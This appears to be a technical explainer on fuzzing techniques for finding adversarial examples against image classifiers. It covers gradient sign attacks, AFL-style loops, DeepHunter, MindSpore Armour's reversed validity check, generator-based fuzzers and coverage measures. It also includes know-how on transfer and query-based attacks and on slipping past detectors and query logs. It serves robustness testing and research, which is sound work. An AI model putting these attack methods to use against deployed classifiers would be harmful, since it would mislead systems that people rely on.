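# Fuzzing-based generation of imperceptible, transferable adversarial examples for image classifiers

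## What adversarial examples and fuzzing are

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, although a person would still give it the original label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes the usual illustration, two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye. A classifier names the animal correctly in the original but not in the altered copy. Fuzzing is a method of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer repeatedly mutates inputs, runs the software on each one, and keeps those that cause new behavior. Since 2017, researchers have built fuzzers that search for adversarial images.

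Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a close, visually similar image that the network misclassified. The idea is older for simpler models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, points to work from 2004 on linear spam filters.

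### Classifiers, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Each image in MNIST, a standard test dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Values usually run from 0 to 255, though many papers rescale them to between 0 and 1.

The classifier maps this list to one score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual design, in which a stack of layers produces raw scores (logits). The last step, the softmax, turns these into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so we can treat each one as a probability. The label f(x) is the class with the highest score.

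A loss function measures how badly the model does on an image x with true class y. The common choice is cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

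The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ(x, y), makes this practical. It has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel slightly raises the loss, a negative entry means that darkening it slightly does, and the size of the entry is how fast the loss changes. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

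### The formal definition

Write δ for the perturbation, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed image and the original, and ε for the perturbation budget. An untargeted adversarial example satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and a targeted one satisfies

f(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. The changed image must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 255. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the other way round: they fixed the target class and looked for the smallest δ that reached it. Much later work fixes the budget and raises the loss as far as it can within it.

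Targeted examples are harder to find but sometimes more informative. ImageNet, a large photo dataset, has 1,000 classes, including several breeds of sled dog. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, considered it uninteresting if a model mistook one such breed for another, so they also targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

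The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is a proxy for the requirement that the image still look the same to a person, since neither formula includes human perception directly. How good a proxy it is depends on the norm used to measure δ.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Nearly all of this literature uses p-norms, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes, and setting it to 2 gives Euclidean distance. As p approaches infinity, the result approaches the largest absolute change, which is the L∞ norm. L0 counts the changed pixels and is called a norm by convention.

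Changing a four-pixel greyscale image from (120, 64, 200, 33) to (123, 64, 196, 33) adds the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0). The table compares this perturbation with one that brightens every pixel by 2.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (3, 0, −4, 0) | δ = (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √16 = 4 |
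| L∞ | largest single change | 4 | 2 |

The perturbation in the right-hand column is larger under L0 and L1 but smaller under L2 and L∞, so a claim that one method produces smaller perturbations than another means little unless the norm is clear. Carlini and Wagner use L0, L2 and L∞ and concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

L∞ is the most common choice in work on gradient attacks. A budget of ε = 8 allows all pixels to change at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. For MNIST, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a much larger budget in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, or about 64 levels out of 255. They argued that each MNIST pixel encodes little more than ink or no ink, and that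 people can still read the digits without difficulty. This only requires the digits to stay readable, which is a weaker standard than requiring the change to go unnoticed.

### The gradient sign step

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the fast gradient sign method, the simplest way to turn the gradient into an adversarial example:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

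They argue that this crude step works because networks behave almost linearly near a given image. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight has size 0.01, moving each pixel by 2 levels in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 784 × 0.01 × 2, or about 15.7. The small changes add up because each one raises the score, yet the L∞ norm of the perturbation is only 2.

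Random changes mostly cancel out. If the signs in the same example are random, the score typically changes by about 0.56, which is 28 times less (28 is the square root of 784), and the gap widens as images get larger. Real networks are not linear, but Szegedy and colleagues measured a similar effect in two small MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers. Adversarial examples built against these networks, with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, were all misclassified, while random noise five times as strong caused errors on 5% of images or fewer. Classic fuzzers mutate inputs at random, which is a serious handicap when they have to stay within a small distortion budget.

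The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))).

Here α is the step size. Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 120 stays between 112 and 128. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen class t and the plus sign with a minus, so that the steps lower the loss for t. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 8, ten steps. They compared the single-step and iterated forms on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single step roughly halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but raising ε had little further effect until it passed 32. The iterated form lowered accuracy further, with finer changes to the image. Neither form guarantees that a particular image will be misclassified.

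Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified the iterated form as projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and started it from random points inside the budget. Runs from 100,000 starting points around a single image ended with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. This is still unproven, but the method is now the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

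### How software fuzzing works

Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin coined the name "fuzz" for a class project in 1988. His team fed random input to UNIX utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of those they tested. They used a simple oracle (the rule for deciding whether a program has failed) that counted any crash or hang as a failure.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, still relies on that oracle but chooses its inputs with more care. It works in a loop:

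1. The user supplies a program and at least one small example file. The files form a queue of seeds.
2. AFL takes the next file from the queue and trims it as far as it can without changing which parts of the program run.
3. It mutates the file. At first it goes through a fixed series of changes, such as flipping bits, adding to or subtracting from integers, and writing in extreme values. Then it applies between 2 and 128 changes in a row.
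4. It runs the program on each mutant. Counters that the compiler has inserted record which jumps between blocks of code ("edges") the program took, and roughly how often.
5. If a mutant takes a new edge, or takes a known edge a markedly different number of times, it joins the queue. If the program crashes or hangs, AFL saves the file for a person to inspect.

The feedback in steps 4 and 5 lets the fuzzer progress gradually. A mutant that gets slightly further into the program becomes the starting point for more mutants, some of which get further still. Purely random files would almost never reach code behind several checks in a row.

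### What carries over to a classifier

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applied this design to neural networks, with images as the seeds. Its mutator adds random noise to the pixels instead of flipping bits, and can optionally limit the L∞ distance between a mutant and the original image it descends from. The distance has to be measured from the original because small changes would otherwise add up to a large one over many generations.

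Edge coverage is of little use for fuzzing neural networks. A network is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications, and the branches in its code depend largely on the sizes of the matrices and very little on the pixel values. As Odena and Goodfellow point out, very different images will often run the same lines and take the same branches, so AFL would find few new edges. Classifier fuzzers therefore track the values computed inside the network. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) treats an image that activates a previously inactive neuron the way AFL treats an input that reaches a new edge. It is an open question whether new activations lead to errors in the way that new code leads to bugs.

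A classifier also does not crash. It returns a label for any image of the right size, and nothing in the output shows whether that label is wrong. The nearest thing to a crash is a numerical failure. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately bad implementation of the loss, and their fuzzer quickly found inputs that produced invalid numbers, although no image in the dataset did so. To detect ordinary misclassification, a fuzzer needs an oracle. The usual one comes from the definition of an adversarial example and requires a mutant within the budget to keep the label of its seed. Zhang and Sui compare the mutant's label with the model's label for the seed. If the seed's label was already wrong, a changed label could be a correction, so a tester who wants adversarial examples should first discard seeds that the model misclassifies.

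Unlike compiled code, a network also has a gradient with respect to its input. Zhang and Sui's loop can mutate at random or take gradient sign steps. With gradient steps, the fuzzer closely resembles an ordinary attack, and the only parts of fuzzing left are the queue and the rule for keeping images.

### Access to the model

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, while a query-based attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide query-based attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based ones, which use only the final label. They report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker makes the example with full access to a surrogate model and then submits it to the target model. This may require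 no queries to the target, although some attackers first use the target's outputs to train the surrogate.

The term "grey-box" means different things in software testing and security research. Testers call AFL grey-box because it records coverage but does not analyse the program, and Zhang and Sui use the word in the same sense for their fuzzer. In security research, it means that the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. A fuzzer that reads neuron activations needs access to the network itself, even if it never computes a gradient, so it could not run against a remote service that returns only labels.

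### Unseen, transferable and undetected

Three properties of an adversarial example are easy to confuse. Imperceptibility is how hard the perturbation is for people to notice. Transferability is whether the example also fools other models. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) says an untargeted example transfers if both the surrogate and the target model misclassify it. Detector evasion is whether the attack gets past automated tests that try to flag adversarial images or suspicious sequences of queries. A fuzzer may achieve any one of these without the others.

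Imperceptibility and transfer tend to conflict, because a smaller budget leaves less room for changes that would also affect other models. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made on one small network caused it to misclassify every image, but caused errors on only 6.6% of images in a slightly larger network of the same type. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on ImageNet in *Fuzziness-tuned* ("fuzziness" here, like "fuzzy" in some other titles, is unrelated to fuzzing). At ε = 8, even attacks designed for transfer succeeded about 35 percentage points less often on five other models than on the surrogate. Success on the other models rose slowly towards 100% as the budget increased. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), treats attack success, transferability and imperceptibility as separate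 measurements.

Detectors may not respond to the same changes that people notice. A query-based fuzzer might send a service thousands of near-copies of one photograph before it finds one that the classifier mislabels. The final image could be indistinguishable from the original, but the query log would still reveal the search. A shift in overall brightness is obvious to any viewer but might pass a test for pixel-level noise.

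## The fuzzing loop applied to an image classifier

Much of the later work on fuzzing classifiers builds on DeepHunter or uses it as a baseline. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, kept AFL's queue and coverage feedback, but replaced bit flips with changes to images and crashes with changes of label. Slightly simplified, their loop is:

```
queue  = batches of correctly classified images
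errors = empty

while time remains:
    batch = choose(queue)              # prefers batches it has fuzzed less
    survivors = empty
    for each seed sampled from batch:
        repeat as often as the schedule allows:
            mutant = mutate(seed)
            if mutant == seed:  continue         # found no valid change
            if label(mutant) != label(seed):
                add mutant to errors
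            else:
                add mutant to survivors
    if survivors increase coverage:
        add survivors to queue as a new batch

mutate(seed):
    repeat up to TRY_NUM times:
        t = random pixel change, or random affine change
            if the seed's history contains no affine change yet
        mutant = t(seed), with random parameters
        if valid(reference, mutant):  return mutant
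    return seed
```

Xie and colleagues start from 1,000 MNIST test images that the model classifies correctly, split into ten batches of 100 because a network can classify many images in one pass. For example, the fuzzer might pick a batch containing a handwritten 3, sample that image and brighten it slightly. If the model still classifies the mutant as a 3, the fuzzer keeps it for that round. The fuzzer then measures the coverage of all the mutants kept in that round, which in the simplest case is the share of the network's neurons they activate. If they increase coverage, they all enter the queue, including any that added none themselves.

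The fuzzer may rotate the brightened 3 in a later round and add noise in the next. If the model now classifies the image as an 8, the fuzzer saves it as an error and does not put it back in the queue.

The queue matters because one mild change is rarely enough to cause an error. In one of the 24-hour runs, on the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet-20, the fuzzer used the simplest coverage measure and found no new coverage after 24 batches. From then on, every mutant was a single step away from an image already in the queue, and the run produced no errors. With five other coverage measures, the fuzzer found between 6,100 and 7,900 distinct errors per run on the same network.

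### Mutations and the label they are supposed to preserve

DeepHunter has eight mutations. Four change pixel values. Brightness adds the same amount everywhere, contrast multiplies every value by the same factor, blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and noise adds random amounts. The other four (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation) are affine changes, which move pixels.

DeepHunter uses the usual oracle, which counts an error when the classifier labels a mutant differently from the original image. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) states the underlying assumption as O(x′) = O(x) for every mutant x′ of an image x, where O gives the correct label. Nobody has to label the mutants, so testing thousands of them is practical, but every reported error depends on this assumption.

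Large changes to an image easily break an oracle that copies the seed's label. A 6 turned upside down, for example, becomes a 9. If the model classifies it as a 9, the fuzzer reports an error although the model is right, and if the model still classifies it as a 6, the fuzzer misses a real error. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) warns that invalid inputs make the results of such testing unreliable. It counts an input as valid if it belongs to the domain the model is meant for. The oracle also needs the changed image to stay in the seed's class, since the upside-down 6 is a valid digit but gets the wrong label.

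DeepHunter's three safeguards limit the parameters of each mutation, allow at most one affine change in an image's whole history, and cap the change in pixel values. The published conference version of *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the best case, 98% of mutants were valid and kept the meaning of the seed.

A valid mutant may still look obviously altered. DeepHunter's project page, *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, shows a 3 that the fuzzer surrounds with dots over 14 intermediate steps, until the dots resemble a rectangle or zero and the model misclassifies the image. The 3 is still readable, so the error is legitimate by DeepHunter's standard, but the dots are obvious. The 2018 paper's wording can mislead, because Xie and colleagues write that the fuzzer should discard "imperceptible" images, meaning images that people cannot recognise.

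### The validity rule on a 28 × 28 image

The cap on pixel changes combines two norms. For an image with n pixels, a mutant is valid if

- L∞ ≤ 255, when L0 < α·n;
- L∞ < β·255, otherwise.

α and β are fractions between 0 and 1. The first line imposes no limit because an 8-bit pixel cannot change by more than 255, so a mutant that changes few enough pixels may change them by any amount. If it changes more pixels than that, it may change each one only moderately.

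The fuzzer in MindSpore Armour, a security library for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, cites DeepHunter as its reference. Its source code, *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing*, sets α to 0.02 and β to 0.2. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, α·n is 15.68 and β·255 is 51. Up to 15 pixels may therefore go from black to white. If 16 or more pixels change, none may change by more than 50 levels.

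Neither allowance is small. Fifty levels is about three times the ε = 16 that Kurakin and colleagues treated as slight noise, though less than the 64 levels that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed on MNIST. Fifteen white pixels on a black background are easy to see.

DeepHunter applies the rule to the total change since the start, not just to the latest mutation. It compares each mutant with a reference image, which is the original seed until an affine change occurs. After that, the pixels no longer line up with the original, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would be meaningless. The pseudocode therefore applies the same affine change to the original and uses the result as the new reference. The paper's formal definition instead uses the mutant as it was just after the affine change. Under that definition, brightening or noise added before the affine change no longer counts, so a mutant can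 use up the pixel allowance twice.

### MindSpore Armour reverses the rule

The comment above MindSpore Armour's validity check describes the published rule, which accepts a mutant if few pixels have changed and otherwise checks the size of the largest change. The code does the opposite, requiring only that L∞ be below 256 if more than 2% of the pixels have changed, but below 51 if 2% or fewer have. MindSpore's English documentation has the same two branches in the same order. The table applies both versions to a 28 × 28 image with 8-bit pixels.

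| Change | L0 | L∞ | Published rule | MindSpore's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel by 100 levels | 1 | 100 | valid | rejected |
| 15 pixels from black to white | 15 | 255 | valid | rejected |
| 16 pixels from black to white | 16 | 255 | rejected | valid |
| every pixel by 50 levels | 784 | 50 | valid | valid |
| every pixel by 60 levels | 784 | 60 | rejected | valid |
| black and white swapped throughout | 784 | 255 | rejected | valid |

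In effect, the code does not limit widespread changes. It would accept a photographic negative or a picture of a different digit, but reject an image with a single pixel 51 levels too bright. Only the user's choice of mutation parameters can keep mutants close to the original. The example configuration in the documentation includes 90-degree rotations, which turn a 1 into a dash, and gradient sign steps with budgets of 0.2 to 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, or 51 to 102 levels.

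Swapping the branches back would not fully fix this. The code compares each mutant with its immediate parent instead of a reference image, so a pixel that brightens by 50 levels per generation can go from black to nearly white in five generations. It also compares a rotated mutant with its unrotated parent, so the published rule would reject most rotations of a white digit on black. DeepHunter's own pseudocode has a similar flaw, because it runs the check before it updates the reference. The example images in the documentation also have pixel values between 0 and 1. If the mutants stay on that scale, L∞ cannot exceed 1, and both branches accept everything in either order.

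Unlike DeepHunter's loop, MindSpore's fuzzer returns a mutant to the queue whenever coverage increases, without first checking whether the model misclassified it, so an image that already fools the model can be mutated again. Anyone using this fuzzer to look for small perturbations should separately measure the final image's distance from the original seed.

### Choosing which seeds to mutate

DeepHunter prefers batches that it has not fuzzed often. If f(B) is the number of times it has fuzzed batch B, it selects the batch with probability

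P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ, while f(B) < (1 − p_min)·γ, and P(B) = p_min from then on.

With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.2 (values chosen only for illustration), a new batch has probability 1, a batch that has been through five rounds has probability 0.75, and one that has been through 16 or more has probability 0.2.

Within a batch, a second rule decides how many mutants each image gets. It estimates how much room the image has left under the validity rule:

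β·255·n − Σ|x − reference|.

With the settings above, an unmodified MNIST image has room for 0.2 × 255 × 784 = 39,984 levels of total pixel change. If the fuzzer has already brightened every pixel by 30, it has used 23,520 levels and 16,464 remain, so the image gets fewer attempts. The fuzzer therefore spends less time on images for which almost any further change would be invalid.

Xie, Chen and colleagues compared several selection rules on LeNet-4, a small MNIST classifier, with 500 seeds and 2,000 iterations. DeepHunter's rule led to 2,096 errors. Picking seeds uniformly at random led to 2,030, so DeepHunter's formula added very little. The rules from TensorFuzz and DeepTest (an earlier tool for testing driving models), which favour the newest seeds, led to only 680 and 677 errors. Random testing without coverage feedback found 390. Similarly, in the larger experiments in the 2019 conference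 paper, spreading effort across diverse seeds generally mattered more than favouring recent ones.

Error counts do not tell us how many different seeds the errors came from. A fuzzer could find 2,000 errors by mutating a handful of images that were already close to being misclassified. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, measured this directly, as the share of initial seeds that led to at least one misclassified mutant. They used all the correctly classified test images from four datasets (MNIST, house numbers, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100) and ran 15,000 iterations for each combination of selection rule and coverage measure. On average the results were:

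| Selection rule | Seeds that led to an error |
|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | 6.99% |
| DeepHunter | 64.61% |
| Equalized Sampling | 77.58% |

The low figure for TensorFuzz results from how it picks seeds. It shortlists the five newest entries in the queue and one drawn at random from the whole queue, then picks one of the six with equal probability. Five picks in six therefore go to the newest entries, which are usually mutants of seeds it has just used.

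DeepHunter's rule has a milder form of this problem. It keeps a separate count for each mutant, starting at zero, so a seed whose mutants keep raising coverage can have dozens of descendants in the queue, each with a high chance of selection. Vekariya and colleagues propose Equalized Sampling, which counts all mutations under the original seed and skips that seed's descendants once the count exceeds 100. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed the share of productive seeds by only about one percentage point.

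These percentages don't measure vulnerability to imperceptible perturbations. Vekariya and colleagues dropped norm limits to test models on fog, rain, motion blur, zoom blur and lighting changes, which alter the whole image and easily exceed a strict limit. They meant the errors to be realistic and many of the changes to be visible. A seed counts toward the 77.58% if just one of its many mutants fools the model, so that figure is not an attack success rate.

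I expect all three figures to be lower under a budget such as ε = 8, but the effect on their ranking is hard to predict. Some seeds may have no misclassified neighbour within the budget, or none that random mutation can find, and treating all seeds equally would then waste a lot of effort on them. TensorFuzz's rule still looks like a poor choice for anyone who wants adversarial versions of many different images.

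### Running the loop in batches

The tensor-based fuzzer that Zhang and Sui published in June 2026 enforces a strict limit on pixel changes and is meant to search faster within it. Its input is a set of specifications, each consisting of an image, an allowed range for every pixel, and the class that the model should keep assigning. Zhang and Sui build the range check and the class check into the network as extra layers with no trainable parameters, so one forward pass can test a whole batch of mutants, each against its own specification. Seed selection, mutation and coverage tracking also run on the whole batch at once. After each mutation, the fuzzer moves any out-of-range pixel back into its range, so every error it reports is within the limit.

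The second change is that the fuzzer sets its step size as a fraction s of the allowed range instead of using a fixed step. At ε = 8, a mid-grey pixel has a range of 16 levels, so s = 0.1 gives steps of 1.6 levels. The fraction grows each time the fuzzer returns to the same seed, according to 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of earlier selections. Starting from 0.1, it reaches 0.19 on the second selection and about 0.65 on the tenth. A seed that gives no result with small steps therefore gets larger ones within the same limits.

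The fuzzer can either use one step size for all pixels, based on the average range, or scale the step separately for each pixel. For a photograph with the same ε everywhere, this makes little difference, because the steps differ only where the specification cuts the range off at black or white. A pixel with value 3, for example, can fall by 3 and rise by 8, so its step is 1.1 levels instead of 1.6. Separate scaling is more useful if the tester sets different ranges across the image, such as smaller ones in a clear sky, where noise stands out, than in grass.

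Zhang and Sui tested six networks on more than 400 specifications from traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In the same time, their fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a sequential version and found four times as many violations. If the two figures come from comparable runs, it found about a tenth as many violations per input, presumably because the easiest errors turn up early.

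The comparison also slightly overstates the method's improvement over DeepHunter. Zhang and Sui describe DeepHunter as handling one input at a time, but the 2018 version already classified mutants in batches. It did not run mutation and feedback in parallel, so the gain over a well-implemented DeepHunter would probably be less than 40-fold.

### Replacing hand-written mutations with a generator

All the mutations so far are either hand-written operations or gradient steps. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) instead trains a network to produce the changes. It uses CycleGAN, a method for translating images between two styles, such as photographs and Van Gogh paintings. CycleGAN trains one generator, G, to translate from the first style to the second and another, F, to translate back. A discriminator for each style is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and an additional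 loss penalises the generators if translating an image to the other style and back does not return roughly the original.

CAGFuzz makes use of the fact that the round trip is not exact:

1. Split the dataset into two equal halves and train CycleGAN to translate between them.
2. Take an image x from the pool and send it through both generators, x′ = F(G(x)). The small reconstruction error is the perturbation.
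3. Run x and x′ through VGG-19, an existing image classifier, and take the output of its last fully connected layer as a feature vector for each.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and keep x′ if it is above 0.9.
5. Run x′ through the model under test and return it to the pool if it activates a larger share of the neurons than x did.

Zhang and colleagues argue that L0 and L∞ limits such as DeepHunter's only keep two images visually consistent, whereas deep features indicate whether they still depict the same thing. This argument has some merit for the oracle, because a slight shift changes many pixel values without changing what the image shows, and a good feature extractor should largely ignore it. Feature similarity is a much weaker check on whether a perturbation is visible. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between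 the feature vectors, and no simple formula converts that into levels per pixel. VGG-19 is also a classifier of the kind that adversarial examples fool, so its features might change a lot under a perturbation that people can barely see, or barely change under an obvious one.

The written description and the pseudocode also differ. The pseudocode generates several candidates from each image, ranks them by similarity and keeps the best k. It doesn't apply the 0.9 threshold, so it keeps k candidates even if all of them are poor. It also doesn't check whether the model misclassifies an image before adding it to the output. Zhang and colleagues call everything their generator produces an adversarial example, so they use the term more broadly than the definition given earlier, which requires the model to make an error.

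CAGFuzz trains its generator without using the model under test. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since they want to reuse the same images on other models. But the generator then has no information about which changes cause errors, so the fuzzer has to find them by trial.

*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. A discriminator pushes the perturbed images to look real, and a further loss term rewards perturbations that fool the model under test. A control module records the coverage and errors that each seed and mutation leads to, and uses them to adjust the choice of seeds and the generator.

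Dan and colleagues give a reasonable argument for this feedback. They point to earlier work in which different mutations activated different neurons, so no mutation is best for every seed, yet DeepHunter chooses among its eight at random regardless of the results so far. They report that their fuzzer reaches higher coverage and finds more errors than earlier fuzzers. However, their pseudocode for the testing phase trains the generator once, before the loop starts, and has no step that adjusts it afterwards. The pseudocode is otherwise very similar to CAGFuzz's loop. It is therefore difficult to judge how much of the improvement comes from the feedback and how much from training the generator against the target.

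AdapFuzzer also selects its initial seeds for diversity. It repeatedly draws a few random candidates and adds the one whose nearest seed in the queue is farthest away. The distances come from separate networks trained on ImageNet to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. A queue built this way should cover many classes, but it may not cover the variety within a class, because the training shrinks the distances between images of the same class.

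## Coverage measures and whether they lead to adversarial examples

A coverage measure determines which mutants a fuzzer returns to its queue. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists 48 measures for ordinary feedforward networks alone. These fall roughly into two kinds. Some count the internal states that a set of images has reached, and others measure how far an image's activations lie from those of earlier images.

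### Counting neurons and sections

DeepXplore, a 2017 tool that searches for images on which similar models disagree, introduced neuron coverage. For a set of images T, a threshold t and the network's neurons N,

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

Here out(n, x) is the neuron's activation, rescaled so that the lowest activation in its layer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) prints the formula with "for all x" instead of "for some x". That must be a slip, because adding images could then never raise the coverage. Because of the rescaling, a mutation that doubles every activation in a layer leaves the layer's coverage unchanged.

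Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. Across eight networks, sets of 100 unmodified images covered an average of 85.6% of the neurons at t = 0, 22.8% at t = 0.2 and 1.2% at t = 0.75. Sun, Huang and colleagues object in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images are enough to reach 100%. At a low threshold, a fuzzer therefore soon runs out of new neurons to activate, which probably explains DeepHunter's unsuccessful run on ResNet-20.

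Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They first record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data, lowₙ and highₙ. K-multisection coverage splits this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the images reach:

KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k·|N|).

Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range. Each neuron has two such regions, one below lowₙ and one above highₙ, so

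NBC(T) = (number of outer regions reached) / (2·|N|).

The table shows all three measures for a layer of four neurons, A to D. Each neuron has a training range of 0 to 1, and the measures use k = 4 and t = 0.5. The percentages are running totals.

| Image | Activations (A, B, C, D) | Neuron coverage | K-multisection | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.0 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/16 = 25% | 0% |
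| 2 | 1.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.0 | 3/4 = 75% | 6/16 = 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.0, 0.3 | 75% | 9/16 = 56.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0, 0.1, 0.0, 1.2 | 4/4 = 100% | 56.3% | 1/8 = 12.5% |

Image 2 activates C for the first time and moves B and C into new sections, so it raises both neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage. Image 3 activates no new neuron but moves B, C and D into new sections, so a fuzzer using k-multisection coverage keeps it and a fuzzer using neuron coverage drops it. Image 4 activates D for the first time, so a fuzzer using neuron coverage keeps it. A fuzzer using k-multisection coverage drops it because D's activation is above its training range, where that measure has no sections.

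### Measuring distance between activations

The other measures treat a layer's activations as a vector, a(x). TensorFuzz stores the vectors it has seen and counts an image as new coverage if its nearest stored neighbour is more than a chosen distance L away:

min ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ > L, taken over all stored images x′.

There is no total to reach, so TensorFuzz reports a number of clusters where the measures above give a percentage.

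Surprise coverage compares an image with the training data. Vekariya and colleagues give three ways of scoring the surprise:

- The likelihood-based score is −log f̂(x), where f̂ is an estimate of how densely the training vectors lie around a(x).
- The distance-based score is a ratio, dₐ/d_b. The distance dₐ runs from a(x) to its nearest training vector in the predicted class, and d_b runs from that training vector to the nearest one in any other class.
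- The Mahalanobis score is (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the predicted class. It counts a deviation for more if the class rarely varies in that direction.

To turn the scores into a coverage measure, the tester picks an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one image's score.

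Latent space class dispersion is simpler. It defines each class's centre as the mean vector of that class's training images. It then computes the average distance from the test images of each true class to that class's centre, and averages the results over the classes. It is not a percentage either, and it reached 193 in one of Vekariya and colleagues' experiments.

Their fuzzer does not use these definitions directly. With a surprise measure, it keeps a mutant that scores higher than its parent, whether or not the mutant fills a new bucket. With class dispersion, it keeps a mutant that lies farther from its class centre than its parent does. Both rules reward steady movement away from familiar images rather than visiting as many states as possible. This may explain why, on three of the four datasets, the errors found with the likelihood-based score filled fewer of that score's buckets than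 the original test images did (on traffic signs, 32.5% against 49.1%).

These measures are also computed on the network's last fully connected layer, which has one output per class. In that layer, an input's distance from a class centre is closely related to how clearly the network still recognises the class, so the measures give the fuzzer information about the label that counts of hidden neurons do not.

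### Why unvisited states might hide errors

Coverage matters in ordinary software because a test cannot expose a bug in code that it never runs. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) makes a similar argument for neural networks using equivalence classes. A coverage measure divides all possible inputs into classes, and if the division is proper, testing one input from every class exercises every behaviour of the network.

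Adversarial examples cast doubt on that condition. A mutant of image 1 with activations 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0 activates the same neurons and reaches the same sections as its seed, so it counts as redundant under both measures. Yet it may be much closer to misclassification than the seed, and the next mutation could have changed the label. Finer sections are of limited help because k-multisection coverage is measured for each neuron separately. Four images could fill all 16 sections in the example, although the sections can combine in 4⁴ = 256 ways.

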